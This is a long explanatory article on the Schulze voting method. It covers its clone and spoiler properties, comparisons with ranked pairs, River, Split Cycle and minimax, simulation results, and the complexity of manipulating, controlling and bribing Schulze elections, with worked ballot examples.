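Every voter ranks E below D, and 28 of the 30 rank E directly below D. If E doesn't run, A wins. A beats B by 18 to 12, and B's strongest path back to A goes through D and C, with links of 17, 20 and 19, so its strength is 17.

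If E runs, B wins. B beats E by 19 votes to 11, E beats C by 20 to 10, and C beats A by 19 to 11, which gives a path from B to A with strength 19. A's strongest path to B is still the direct link, with strength 18. B also defeats C, D and E, with path strengths of 19 to 18 in each case.

The two voters who rank D, B, E, C, A cause the change. They prefer D to B but B to E, so B has 17 supporters against D and 19 against E. E is nearly a clone of D, but B beats it more heavily, while E beats C just as heavily as D does. If those two voters moved E up one place, D and E would be exact clones and A would win.

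### Measuring how close two candidates are to being clones

*Independence of Approximate Clones* uses two measures of closeness. The first, α, is the share of voters who rank somebody between the two candidates. The second, β, is the average number of candidates that voters rank between them. Both are zero for exact clones and 2/30, or about 0.07, for D and E.

The measures differ when a few voters place the pair far apart. Suppose ten voters rank 100 candidates. Nine rank X and Y next to each other, and the tenth ranks X first and Y last. Then α is 0.1, but β is 9.8, because the tenth voter puts 98 candidates between them.

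Some closeness arises by chance. A ranking of m candidates contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs, of which m − 1 are neighbours, so α averages (m − 2)/m over all the pairs in an election. The average is 0.5 with four candidates and 0.8 with ten.

### Closeness alone is not enough

The obvious way to extend the clone criterion is to require that either of two similar candidates can withdraw without changing whether one of the pair wins or which outsiders win. No rule that elects the majority's choice between two candidates can meet this requirement. Suppose 1,000 voters rank A, B, C, another 1,000 rank C, B, A, and one ranks A, C, B. Only the last voter ranks C between A and B. A beats each rival by 1,001 to 1,000 and wins. If A withdraws, B must win to meet the requirement, but C beats B by 1,001 to 1,000.

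The paper therefore also tests a weaker requirement, that at least one of the two can withdraw harmlessly. The 30-voter election meets it, because B still wins if D withdraws instead of E. But the Schulze method, ranked pairs and instant-runoff voting can all fail even this requirement once there are four candidates, however small α or β is. These 1,300 ballots, which follow the paper's construction, show how the Schulze method and ranked pairs fail.

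| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 644 | D, A, B, C |
| 637 | C, A, B, D |
| 10 | B, C, A, D |
| 4 | D, C, A, B |
| 3 | C, A, D, B |
| 2 | A, B, D, C |

Only 13 voters, or 1%, separate A from B.

| Link | Votes |
|---|---|
| A beats B | 1,290 to 10 |
| B beats C | 656 to 644 |
| C beats A | 654 to 646 |
| A beats D | 652 to 648 |
| D beats B | 651 to 649 |
| C ties with D | 650 to 650 |

Under the Schulze method, A wins, defeating B by 1,290 to 654, C by 656 to 654 and D by 652 to 651. But A wins only because its near-clone B is also running. If B withdraws, A loses the path to C that went through B, and C wins. If A withdraws, D wins.

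### When the protection survives

With three candidates, the Schulze method and ranked pairs meet the weaker requirement whenever they produce a single winner. Suppose A and B are the similar pair, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If C wins, B can withdraw and C still wins, because C beats A. If A or B wins, A can withdraw and B wins, because B beats C. Instant-runoff voting has the same guarantee only when at most a third of the voters separate the pair.

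The paper extends this result to any number of candidates, provided that the Smith set has at most three members and no two candidates tie head to head. The extended result applies to every rule that chooses from the Smith set and ignores candidates outside that set, so it covers the Schulze method.

Schulze's theorem about exact clones also implies a guarantee for the stricter requirement. Suppose everyone ranks all the candidates and t voters separate X from Y. If the winner's path to each rival is stronger than the rival's path back by more than 2t voters, either X or Y can withdraw safely.

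To see why, suppose we move Y next to X on those t ballots before Y withdraws. No link changes by more than t voters, so no path strength does either, and the winner still defeats everyone. X and Y are now exact clones, so Y can withdraw without changing the result. Removing Y leaves the same ballots whether or not we moved Y first, so the winner also stays the same when Y withdraws from the original ballots.

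If ten of 1,000 voters separate the pair, a lead of more than 20 voters over every rival is therefore enough. In the 1,300-voter election, 13 voters separate A from B, but A leads D by only one voter and C by two, which is too little for the guarantee to apply. The guarantee helps little when many voters separate the pair. If a quarter of all voters do, the winner must lead every rival by more than half the electorate.

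### Tests on real ballots

*Independence of Approximate Clones* also looks for near-clones in three collections of real rankings:

- **Scottish local elections:** 1,070 elections with between 3 and 14 candidates. The analysis uses only ballots that rank everyone, which leaves between 43 and 2,905 voters per election.
- **Figure skating:** 48 competitions in which seven to nine judges ranked between 14 and 30 skaters.
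- **Small-group deliberation:** 2,581 votes in which five people ranked four statements that a language model had drafted from their opinions. The organisers used the Schulze method to combine the rankings.

None of the Scottish elections contains exact clones, even though parties often ran several candidates. In the average election, 24% of voters separated the closest pair. Nearly all pairs separated by at most 20% of voters came from the same party, and the closest pair from different parties had an average α of 0.45. But 46% of the skating competitions and 36.5% of the deliberation votes contain exact clones. Having few voters explains only part of this, since random rankings of four statements by five people contain exact clones 17.3% of the time.

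The paper then removes candidates and recounts the ballots under four rules. The table's near-clone columns show how often the stricter requirement held for pairs that at most 20% of voters separated. The columns for losers show the share of elections in which no losing candidate's withdrawal would have changed the winner.

| Rule | Scotland, near-clones | Scotland, losers | Deliberation, near-clones | Deliberation, losers |
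|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff voting | 94% | 93% | 85% | 90% |
| Ranked pairs | 94% | 98% | 83% | 95% |
| Borda count | 84% | 84% | 71% | 78% |
| First-past-the-post | 84% | 68% | 73% | 74% |

The paper's caption labels these figures as failure rates, but its discussion treats them as success rates. The two rules that resist exact clones also do better with near-clones. All four rules did well in the skating competitions, which usually had a clear winner.

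The weaker requirement held for at least 90% of all pairs in every collection, whether or not the candidates were similar. It is easy to meet when one candidate is a favourite and the other is near the bottom of every ballot, because the unpopular one can always be removed. The paper concludes that this requirement may be too weak to be informative in practice.

The paper left the Schulze method out of its test because it was expected to behave much like ranked pairs. For losing candidates, this is a safe assumption. When there is a Condorcet winner, no loser's withdrawal changes the result under either rule. When the Smith set is a cycle of three, both rules elect the same candidate, and withdrawing one of the losers always changes the result. Their success rates can therefore differ only when there are larger cycles or ties. The test also excluded incomplete ballots, which is a greater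 limitation because one way voters separate similar candidates is by leaving some of them unranked.

### Immunity to spoilers

A candidate can spoil an election without resembling another candidate. *Split Cycle* gives a simplified version of the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, which used instant-runoff voting.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 37 | Republican, Democrat, Progressive |
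| 34 | Progressive, Democrat, Republican |
| 29 | Democrat, Progressive, Republican |

Instant-runoff voting eliminates the Democrat first, and the Progressive then beats the Republican by 63 to 37. If the Republican hadn't run, the Democrat would have beaten the Progressive by 66 to 34. The Republican is not a clone of either rival, so this result does not violate independence of clones.

*Split Cycle*, by Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit, proposes a criterion called immunity to spoilers that also covers candidates who are similar but not clones. A rule meets it if, whenever A would win without B and more voters prefer A to B than B to A, either A or B wins when B runs. The criterion applies only when A beats B head-to-head because a newcomer whom a majority prefers to A gives voters a reason to reconsider A. A stricter criterion, stability for winners, requires A to remain a winner under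 the same conditions, so it also prevents B from taking A's place.

The Schulze method elects the Democrat in the Burlington example, with or without the Republican. But in the 30-voter election, E is a spoiler for A. A wins if E doesn't run, and B wins if E does, even though voters prefer A to E by 21 to 9.

According to *Split Cycle*, the rule of that name is the only known rule that passes this test, resists clones, and substantially narrows the field when majorities form a cycle. Berker and colleagues point out that immunity to spoilers and independence of clones don't imply each other.

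### Adding a worse version of a rival

The 30-voter election also shows that the Schulze method fails a test that seems even easier to pass, independence of Pareto-dominated candidates. A candidate is Pareto-dominated if every voter ranks them below the same rival, as every voter ranks E below D. A rule passes the test if removing a Pareto-dominated candidate never changes the winners. The theorist Peter Fishburn had already studied this property under the name "reduction condition".

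Döring, Brill and Heitzig (2025), in *The River Method*, see independence of Pareto-dominated alternatives as a safeguard against people who try to influence a vote by adding options. Under this property, adding an option that every voter ranks below some existing option cannot change the winner. Anyone can create such an option by writing a version of an existing proposal that is worse in every respect. In their counterexample for the Schulze method, which lacks this property, all 64 voters rank B above A.

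| Link | Margin |
|---|---|
| B beats A | 64 |
| E beats A | 18 |
| C beats E | 16 |
| E beats B | 14 |
| B beats C | 12 |
| D beats A | 10 |
| A beats C | 8 |
| C beats D | 6 |
| D beats B | 4 |
| D beats E | 2 |

With A in the race, D wins. D has a path of strength 8 through A to C, and the path can continue from C to E and B without getting weaker. Only C beats D, by 6, so no rival has a path to D stronger than 6.

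Without A, D's best path to C goes through B and has a strength of 4. C therefore defeats D by 6 to 4. C also defeats E by 16 to 12 and B by 14 to 12, so C wins. As in the 30-voter election, the path through the worse copy, A, is stronger than the path through the original, B, because D beats A more heavily than it beats B, and A still beats C by enough.

No two links here have the same margin, so the failure doesn't depend on ties. It is not a failure of immunity to spoilers, though, because A beats C, the candidate who loses out when A enters.

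The method satisfies a weaker version of the property. A candidate whom every voter ranks last never affects the result, because they are outside the Smith set. E and A can change the results in these examples because each ranks below one rival on every ballot but still beats somebody else. A worse copy is also harmless if every voter ranks it directly below the original, because the two are then exact clones. A is not an exact clone of B, because seven of the 64 voters put someone between them.

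*Conquering the Multiverse* (2025) calls it surprising that ranked pairs and Split Cycle also fail the full test. Döring and colleagues prove that their own rule, River, passes it with a suitable tie-break.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

A defender of the Schulze method can reply that every rule based on rankings must let some losing candidates matter. Kenneth Arrow's theorem, first published in 1950, concerns methods that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more candidates into a collective ranking. It shows that no such method can meet all of these conditions:

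- If every voter prefers X to Y, the collective ranking puts X above Y.
- No single voter's preferences always decide the collective ranking.
- The collective order of X and Y depends only on how the voters rank those two.

The Schulze method fails the last condition. In the 30-voter election, adding E reverses the order of A and B, although no voter changes how they rank the two.

A majority cycle shows why a similar limit applies to rules that only choose a winner. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If A wins and B then withdraws, C beats A. Likewise, if B wins, A beats B once C withdraws, and if C wins, B beats C once A withdraws. So any rule that elects the majority's choice when only two candidates run must sometimes elect someone else when a loser withdraws.

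*Split Cycle* argues that rules shouldn't try to prevent every such change. If C beats B heavily, B beats A less heavily, and A beats C by a single vote, electing C is reasonable because C's defeat is the smallest. Without B, electing A would be equally reasonable. The majorities involving B are relevant evidence, even though B loses.

However, Arrow's theorem does not make the Schulze method's two specific failures unavoidable, because Split Cycle is immune to spoilers and River is independent of Pareto-dominated candidates, and both are Condorcet methods. Whether an organisation should prefer one of those rules depends on what else it would have to give up. Split Cycle, for example, leaves several winners more often than Schulze does.

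The Schulze method also limits how much a withdrawal can change. Schulze proves that in an election with at least three candidates, if the sole winner withdraws, a candidate whom only that winner had defeated can't fall to sole last place. Removing the first or last candidate therefore never reverses the order of the rest.

The two failures are also impossible unless the Smith set has at least four members or some candidates tie head to head. If there is a Condorcet winner, removing a loser changes nothing. Otherwise, suppose the Smith set is a cycle of three in which W wins, W beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats W. If Z withdraws, W still wins. If Y withdraws, Z wins instead, but neither criterion forbids this:

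- Y beats Z, so Y is not a spoiler for Z under Holliday and Pacuit's definition.
- Y can't be Pareto-dominated. Only W beats Y within the cycle, so W would have to be the rival whom everyone ranks above Y. Everyone who prefers Y to Z would then also prefer W to Z, and W would beat Z.

*Independence of Approximate Clones* cites earlier research showing that most elections with many voters have a Condorcet winner and that, when there is none, the Smith set usually has at most three members. Spoilers and worse copies should therefore very rarely change the result of a large public election under the Schulze method.

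The risk is greater when a small group votes on many drafts of a text, because ties and larger cycles are more likely. But to exploit this, someone would need to predict the other members' rankings very accurately. In the 30-voter election, E's entry makes B the winner only because two voters rank B between D and E. If only one did, A and B would tie.

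## How does the method compare with other Condorcet rules?

The Schulze method, minimax, ranked pairs, Split Cycle and River all elect the Condorcet winner if there is one. When there is a cycle, they set aside different majorities. In the 21-voter election, the Schulze method, minimax and River elect D, ranked pairs elects A, and Split Cycle declares a tie between A and D.

### Ranked pairs, River and Split Cycle step by step

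Ranked pairs accepts victories from strongest to weakest and skips any that would complete a cycle. The candidate with no accepted defeat wins.

River, which Jobst Heitzig first described in a mailing-list message in 2004, works the same way but also skips any victory over a candidate who already has an accepted defeat.

Split Cycle finds the weakest victory in every cycle and discards all of these at once, so the order in which one takes the victories doesn't matter. The remaining victories count as defeats, and every undefeated candidate wins.

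| Victory | Votes | Ranked pairs | River | Split Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D beats B | 19 to 2 | accepts | accepts | keeps |
| C beats B | 15 to 6 | accepts | skips | keeps |
| A beats C | 14 to 7 | accepts | accepts | keeps |
| B beats A | 13 to 8 | skips | accepts | discards |
| C beats D | 12 to 9 | accepts | skips | discards |
| D beats A | 11 to 10 | skips | skips | discards |
| **Winner** | | **A** | **D** | **A and D** |

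Ranked pairs skips B's victory over A because it has already accepted A's victory over C and C's over B. It skips D's victory over A because A beats C and C beats D.

River skips C's victory over B because it has already accepted B's defeat by D. B's victory over A then completes no cycle, so River accepts it. River skips C's victory over D because it would complete the cycle D, B, A, C, and skips D's victory over A because A already has an accepted defeat. The three accepted victories form the path D, B, A, C, the same path that proved D's win under the Schulze method.

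Split Cycle has to break three cycles. B's victory over A is the weakest in the cycle A, C, B. D's victory over A is the weakest in A, C, D, and C's victory over D is the weakest in A, C, D, B.

Any candidate who wins under Schulze, ranked pairs or River also wins under Split Cycle. The paper *Split Cycle* proves this for Schulze and ranked pairs. Suppose X defeats Y under Split Cycle, meaning X's victory over Y is not the weakest in any cycle. Then every chain of victories from Y back to X contains one weaker than X's victory over Y, so X also defeats Y under Schulze. Ranked pairs would skip X's victory only if it had already accepted a chain from Y to X made of victories at least as strong, and no such chain exists. River could also skip it because Y already had a defeat, but then Y still loses.

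### Can a rejected majority still count as evidence?

Schulze and ranked pairs differ in how they treat B's victory over A, which 13 voters support. Both rules ultimately rank A above B, because A's victory over C and C's victory over B are stronger. Ranked pairs then discards B's victory over A. That leaves D with only its direct 11-to-10 victory over A, which C's 12-to-9 victory over D outweighs.

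The Schulze method uses the full table of links for each comparison. B's link to A is too weak to put B above A, but it is still part of D's path to A, which has a strength of 13.

A supporter of ranked pairs can fairly call this inconsistent, because it treats the evidence as favouring A over B and then uses the opposite claim as a step in the argument for D. Schulze's answer is that electing A means overruling a larger majority, since A's worst loss is by 13 to 8 and D's is by 12 to 9.

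In this election, the full ranking from ranked pairs goes against the majorities slightly less than the Schulze ranking does. Any ranking must go against at least one majority of 13 or more, because every majority in the cycle A, C, B is at least that large. The ranked pairs order, A, C, D, B, also goes against a majority of 11, while the Schulze order, D, A, C, B, also goes against one of 12. The Schulze method, however, picks the winner with the smallest worst loss.

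### Three guarantees and why they hold

The Schulze winner comes from the Smith set. Each member of that set beats every outsider head-to-head, and no chain of victories leads from an outsider to a member, so each member also defeats every outsider when the method compares chains.

**More support never hurts a winner**, a property called monotonicity. Suppose some voters move the winner, W, up their ballots and leave the order of the others alone. Links from W can only get stronger, links to W can only get weaker, and other links don't change. A path that starts or ends at W visits W only once, so paths from W contain none of the weakened links and paths to W contain none of the strengthened ones. W's paths to the others are therefore at least as strong as before, and their paths to W are no stronger, so W still wins.

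Döring and colleagues note that Stable Voting, a newer Condorcet rule that chooses among the Split Cycle winners, lacks this property.

**Reversing every ballot reverses the result.** If 19 voters prefer D to B, then 19 prefer B to D after the reversal. Every path from one candidate to another becomes an equally strong path in the opposite direction, which reverses every defeat. A sole winner defeats every other candidate, and so loses to all of them on the reversed ballots. In the 21-voter election, the order changes from D, A, C, B to B, C, A, D.

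Ranked pairs, River and Split Cycle share all three guarantees. In Schulze's comparison of sixteen rules on eighteen criteria, ranked pairs and River differ from the Schulze method on only one criterion, which concerns the size of the winner's losses. The comparison omits some criteria that the Schulze method fails and a rival passes, such as immunity to spoilers, so it shouldn't be read as a score.

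### A version of minimax for groups

That criterion explains why the Schulze method stays so close to minimax. Minimax compares candidates by their worst loss. Groups that leave somebody out can be compared in the same way, by the strongest link from an outsider to a member. If no two links are equally strong, the Schulze winner always belongs to any group for which this link is as weak as possible.

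To prove this, let s be the strength of that link, and suppose that an outsider, X, wins. No path from X into the group is stronger than s, so any member with a path to X stronger than s would defeat X. Since X wins, no member has such a path. Now form a second group from X and everyone who can reach X by a path stronger than s. This group shares no members with the first. No link stronger than s enters it, because the candidate that link starts from would already belong to it. But every group has an incoming link at least as strong as s, so a link of exactly that strength must enter the second group. That requires two equally strong links, which we have ruled out.

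If a single candidate does as well as any group, that candidate wins under both rules, so the rules can differ only when some larger group does better. Schulze gives an example with 97 voters in which minimax, the Schulze method, ranked pairs and River elect four different candidates.

| Candidate | Losses, with the number of voters on the winning side |
|---|---|
| A | to F 62, to D 54, to C 53 |
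| B | to D 57, to A 52, to F 50 |
| C | to B 56, to E 55 |
| D | to F 58, to C 51 |
| E | to D 63, to A 61, to B 60 |
| F | to E 59, to C 49 |

Minimax elects C, because C's worst loss, with 56 voters on the other side, is the smallest. But C's strongest link to any of the other five has only 53 supporters, fewer than the 56 behind C's worst loss, so the Schulze winner is one of the five. It is B, whose worst loss is the smallest of the five. Ranked pairs elects F and River elects D. Split Cycle leaves B, D and F tied.

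### How often the rules agree in simulations

The earlier figures on agreement with minimax come from Wright (2009), *Objective Measures of Preferential Ballot Voting Systems*, an undergraduate honours thesis at Duke University that some later writers have mistaken for a doctoral thesis. Wright simulated elections with 1,001 voters, each of whom picked a complete ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely. The last column of the table gives the chance that such an election has a Condorcet winner, using figures Wright took from earlier work.

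| Candidates | Elections | Schulze agrees with minimax | Schulze agrees with ranked pairs | Condorcet winner exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100,000 | 100% | 100% | 91.2% |
| 4 | 50,000 | 99.7% | 98.5% | 82.5% |
| 5 | 20,000 | 99.2% | 96.0% | 74.9% |
| 6 | 15,000 | 99.1% | 93.0% | 68.5% |
| 7 | 10,000 | 98.9% | 90.0% | 63.1% |

With seven candidates, about 37% of elections have no Condorcet winner. In those elections, the Schulze method differs from minimax roughly 3% of the time and from ranked pairs about 27% of the time.

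Schulze ran a harder test, with a million simulated elections for each number of candidates. He arranged the victories so that every candidate was in the Smith set, and he ordered the victories by strength at random. Adding up his counts gives the following shares.

| Candidates | Schulze agrees with minimax | With River | With ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.0% | 92.2% | 86.6% |
| 7 | 91.9% | 77.8% | 70.5% |
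| 10 | 92.3% | 66.5% | 58.2% |
| 20 | 95.6% | 46.2% | 37.1% |

These numbers support Schulze's claim that his method stays close to minimax. They don't show how often the choice of method would change the result of a real election, because real voters would very rarely produce a cycle of twenty candidates.

### How often do real elections have no Condorcet winner?

Real voters' rankings resemble one another more than random ones do, so cycles should be rarer. In the tests in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, the withdrawal of one losing candidate would have changed the ranked-pairs winner in about 2% of the Scottish elections and 5% of the small-group votes. That can happen only when there is no Condorcet winner, so as a rough estimate, at least that many had none.

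The true shares are probably not much higher, because this test can miss only larger cycles and some ties. However, the Scottish figure excludes incomplete ballots, and the voters who cast them may have different preferences.

For comparison, when a large electorate ranks four candidates at random, there is no Condorcet winner 17.5% of the time. The small groups also ranked four options, but they had only five members each, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

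When the Smith set is a cycle of three candidates and there are no ties, Schulze, ranked pairs, River and Split Cycle all elect the candidate with the narrowest loss within the cycle. Minimax can instead elect someone outside the cycle. So if Scotland is typical, the choice among the first four rules should matter in well under 2% of large public elections.

*Split Cycle* warns against relying on such estimates because nobody knows the true distribution of preferences and unlikely events can happen. People often said instant-runoff voting was unlikely to reject a Condorcet winner, but it did so in Burlington, and the city then repealed the system.

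### Votes that backfire

Turning up to vote can hurt a voter's favourite under the Schulze method. Take these 21 ballots.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 6 | C, B, D, A |
| 5 | B, A, C, D |
| 3 | A, C, D, B |
| 4 | D, A, B, C |
| 3 | D, A, C, B |

A wins. Its closest comparison is with B. A's path to B goes through C, with links of 15 and 12, while B's best path back is the direct link of 11.

Two more voters then cast ballots, both ranking A, B, C, D. Their ballots raise B's link to D from 11 to 13. D's link to A also has 13 supporters, so B now has a path to A with a strength of 13, while A's best path to B is still only 12. B wins, although A now beats B head to head by 12 to 11. A would have won if the two new voters, who rank A first, had not voted.

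The general criterion, participation, requires that adding ballots that rank X above Y never change the winner from X to Y. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that no Condorcet rule that always picks a single winner can satisfy it, so all such rules share the defect.

*Split Cycle* doesn't regard every such failure as serious. A voter who ranks X above Y may also rank a third candidate above X, and the ballot can help that candidate defeat X. But in the example, both new ballots rank A first. The paper calls the relevant criterion positive involvement, which requires that adding voters who all rank the same winner first doesn't make that winner lose. The objection holds even if everybody always votes, because a rule shouldn't reject a candidate in response to unqualified support. Schulze and ranked pairs both fail this criterion. They also fail its mirror image, which requires that adding voters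 who all rank a loser last doesn't make that candidate win.

Split Cycle passes both tests, but the protection is weaker than it sounds. On the first 21 ballots, A is the only Split Cycle winner. After the two voters arrive, A and B tie. A is still among the winners, as guaranteed, but if the organisers break the tie by drawing lots, A's chance of election falls from 100% to 50%.

A voter can also hurt their favourite candidate by ranking a second choice. Suppose four voters rank only A, five rank B and then A, and seven rank only C.

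| Link | Votes |
|---|---|
| A beats C | 9 to 7 |
| C beats B | 7 to 5 |
| B beats A | 5 to 4 |

B's victory over A is the weakest by either margins or winning votes, so A wins. If A's four supporters add B as their second choice, B beats C by 9 to 7. B already beat A, so B becomes the Condorcet winner and wins the election.

Instant-runoff voting avoids this problem because it doesn't count a voter's second choice until the first is eliminated. But this also means it can't be relied on to elect the candidate who beats everyone else, which is why it eliminated the Democrat in the Burlington example.

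### When the winner or the last candidate leaves

The Schulze order in the original 21-voter election was D, A, C, B. If last-placed B withdraws, D loses its strong path to A, which went through B, and has only its direct 11-to-10 victory over A. A has a stronger path to D through C, with a strength of 12. The new order is A, C, D, so D falls from first to last.

Removing the winner can have a similar effect. The Schulze order on the reversed ballots is B, C, A, D. If B steps down, a recount gives D, C, A, so D moves from last to first. An organisation that fills vacancies from an earlier Schulze count should say in its rules whether it promotes the runner-up or recounts the ballots, because the choice can change who fills the vacancy.

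Ranked pairs doesn't have this problem, at least when no two victories are equally strong. It never accepts a victory over the first-place candidate or by the last-place candidate, so no accepted chain can pass through either of them. Removing one therefore doesn't change which of the other victories the rule accepts, and the remaining candidates keep their order. This is probably the best reason to prefer ranked pairs for a body that wants a dependable ranking and not just a winner.

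### The best case for each rule

Wright compared eleven rules and recommended minimax. Ranked pairs and the Schulze method also did well, but Wright saw no practical gain that would justify asking a sceptical public to accept a more complicated rule. The near-perfect agreement in the simulations makes this argument strong for ordinary elections. It is weaker where someone might nominate clones on purpose, because random rankings hardly ever produce the clones that would expose minimax's main fault.

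Split Cycle suits people who want every loser to have lost to a specific rival whom more voters preferred. It produces more ties than the alternatives, but its inventors argue that the alternatives often avoid ties through a fault, in which a candidate loses who would have won if a rival they beat head to head had not run. In their simulated elections with seven candidates and between 9 and 1,001 voters, this happened in over half of the cases where the Schulze method eliminated at least one Split Cycle winner. They also show that no rule meeting one further mild condition can both prevent such losses and make ties vanish as the electorate grows. An organisation that has to fill a post that evening may reasonably accept the fault in exchange for fewer ties.

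River's advantage is that people can follow the count by hand. With 14 candidates, it accepts exactly 13 victories, while ranked pairs may accept up to 91. The accepted victories form a tree with the winner at the root, and exactly one chain in the tree leads from the winner to any candidate who beat the winner. Döring and colleagues value the tree as a way to answer complaints. The strongest paths from a Schulze winner also form a tree when computed with the Floyd-Warshall algorithm, but a reader still has to check that no rival has a stronger path back.

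River also handles ties more efficiently than ranked pairs. Like the 1987 version of ranked pairs, it can declare a tie among all the candidates who win under some order of the equally strong victories. Döring, Malanowski and Neubert (2025), in *Cost-Free Neutrality for the River Method*, give an algorithm that finds all these winners for River in polynomial time. For ranked pairs, the same task is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known.

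The Schulze method needs no such order, so a single run of the basic algorithm finds every tied winner. With a large electorate, it nearly always elects a single candidate. When majority preferences form a cycle, the winner's worst loss is usually as small as the minimax winner's.

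## How easily can a Schulze election be manipulated?

Voters can sometimes get a better result under the Schulze method by misreporting their preferences. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that the same is true of every rule that always picks a single winner and under which at least three candidates could win, unless one voter dictates the result. Rules can still differ in how often voters have an opportunity to manipulate the result and how hard it is to find.

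### Putting a strong rival last

Suppose 19 voters have these sincere preferences.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 7 | A, B, C |
| 8 | B, A, C |
| 4 | C, A, B |

A beats B by 11 to 8 and C by 15 to 4, so A wins. If B's eight supporters all vote B, C, A, although they like C least, then C beats A by 12 to 7, which creates a cycle. B's path to A through C has links of 15 and 12 votes, both stronger than A's direct link to B, which still has only 11, so B wins.

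This tactic is called burying, and it works here only if all eight voters take part. If one of them votes sincerely, A and B tie, and if two do, A still wins.

The other voters can also respond. If two of C's four supporters move A to first place, C's victory over A shrinks to 10 to 9 and A wins again. But if five of A's seven supporters retaliate by putting B last, C wins, although 15 of the 19 voters like C least.

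Minimax, ranked pairs, River and Split Cycle would also elect B after the burying. Instant-runoff voting would elect A, because it eliminates C first and A then beats B by 11 to 8, no matter where B's supporters rank A.

### What "hard to manipulate" means

In 1989, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested that a voting rule might be safe in practice if working out a successful manipulation took too long. Researchers call this problem easy if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, and hard if it is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem could also be used to solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve in polynomial time.

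Hardness in this sense describes the worst case as elections grow, so many individual elections may still be easy to manipulate. *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control* (2012) shows that these problems can be solved efficiently under both rules when there are few candidates. With three candidates, a coalition has only six rankings to consider, so B's supporters don't need an algorithm. Their tactic works just as well under ranked pairs, even though that rule is hard to manipulate in general.

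An "easy" result means only that manipulators can easily calculate how to vote if they already know everyone else's ballot, as the standard problem assumes. It doesn't measure how hard it is to get that information or persuade enough people to join in.

### How a coalition can work out its ballot

*A Complexity-of-Strategic-Behavior Comparison between Schulze's Rule and Ranked Pairs* (Parkes and Xia, 2012) proved that a single voter can easily find a ballot that manipulates a Schulze election, if one exists. One ballot changes each margin by only one vote, so it can make a candidate the sole winner only if that candidate already ties for first place. Schulze had shown how to construct a ballot that breaks such a tie.

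They also showed that a coalition can easily work out how to stop a candidate from being the sole winner. A coalition of M voters can succeed exactly when some rival's path to the candidate is at most 2M weaker, measured in margins, than the candidate's path to that rival. Under ranked pairs, working out how to elect a candidate and working out how to block one are both NP-hard, even for a single voter.

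Gaspers, Kalinowski and colleagues (2013), in *Coalitional Manipulation for Schulze's Rule*, solved the remaining problem of how a coalition can elect its favourite. They first proved that if a coalition can make a candidate one of the winners, it can do so with every member casting the same ballot. The search is then for a single ranking:

1. Give each rival a ceiling, the greatest strength that the rival's path to the favourite may have in the final count. At first, this is the current strength plus the number of coalition members.
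2. Lower any ceiling that is too high. A rival's ceiling can't exceed the greatest strength that the favourite's path to that rival could reach. If X's link to Y will remain stronger than X's ceiling whatever the coalition does, Y's ceiling can't exceed X's, because X could reach the favourite through Y.
3. Give up if a ceiling falls below the lowest strength to which the coalition could possibly reduce that path.
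4. Otherwise, put the favourite first on the ballot. Among the candidates with the highest remaining ceiling, add one whom somebody already on the ballot can reach by a link at least as strong as that ceiling. Repeat until the ballot is full.

In the 19-voter election, B's eight supporters know the other eleven ballots. On those eleven, A leads B by 11, and A and B each lead C by 3. The eight supporters can move each margin by eight in either direction. B's margin over A can rise only from −11 to −3, but the path from B through C to A can have margins of 11 and 5, so A's ceiling is 5. C's ceiling is also 5, because C's margin over B can rise from −3 to 5.

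The ballot starts with B. B's link to A is too weak, but B's link to C is strong enough, so C comes second. C's link to A can just reach 5, so A comes last, and the algorithm has found the burying ballot B, C, A.

To make the favourite the sole winner, the coalition runs the algorithm with one fewer member and uses the last ballot to break the tie. That ballot may have to differ from the others. *Manipulation and Control Complexity of Schulze Voting* (Menton and Singh, 2012) describes a case in which two members must rank a pair of candidates in opposite orders.

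Gaspers and colleagues also covered voters with unequal weights, such as shareholders, but only when the number of candidates is bounded. *A Note on the Complexity of Manipulating Weighted Schulze Voting* (2018) removed that restriction.

Election officials can use the same calculation. By treating the ballots that haven't arrived as a coalition, they can check whether those ballots could still elect someone else. If not, they can declare the winner early.

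### Changing the voters or the candidates

Researchers also study control, in which the person running an election adds or removes voters or candidates, and bribery, in which someone pays a limited number of voters to change their ballots. The table combines results from several papers. "Elect" means making a chosen candidate win, and "block" means stopping one from winning.

| Action | Schulze, elect | Schulze, block | Ranked pairs, elect | Ranked pairs, block |
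|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting by a coalition | easy | easy | hard | hard |
| Bribery | hard | hard | hard | hard |
| Adding or deleting voters | hard | hard | hard | hard |
| Adding candidates | hard | open | hard | hard |
| Deleting candidates | hard | uncertain | hard | hard |

Parkes and Xia's proof shows why it can be hard to work out which candidates to add to make someone win. Suppose C loses to each of six rivals by a margin of 4, and the organiser may add two newcomers from a long list. Every newcomer loses to C by 6 and beats three particular rivals by 6, which gives C a path of strength 6 to those three. C wins only if the two newcomers together beat all six rivals. With six rivals, the organiser can try every pair, but with hundreds of rivals this becomes exact cover, a well-known NP-hard problem.

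Menton and Singh show that blocking a candidate is easy under the Schulze method in one other case, when the organiser can choose how to split the candidates into groups for preliminary rounds, as in primaries. Finding a split that elects a given candidate is hard. They conclude that the Schulze method is less resistant to control than the best rules known at the time.

But counting the hard entries is a poor way to compare rules, because some forms of control are the same problem under different names. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (Chavrimootoo, Clingerman and colleagues, 2026) reports 64 new such cases across seven rules, including Schulze and ranked pairs.

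The computational difficulty that might deter a briber also makes an audit harder to plan. Auditors want to know an election's margin of victory, the smallest number of ballots that would have to change to alter the result, because it helps them decide how many ballots to check. Reisch, Rothe and Schend, in *The Margin of Victory in Schulze, Cup, and Copeland Elections*, prove that computing this margin is NP-complete for the Schulze method.

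### Withdrawn claims and faulty proofs

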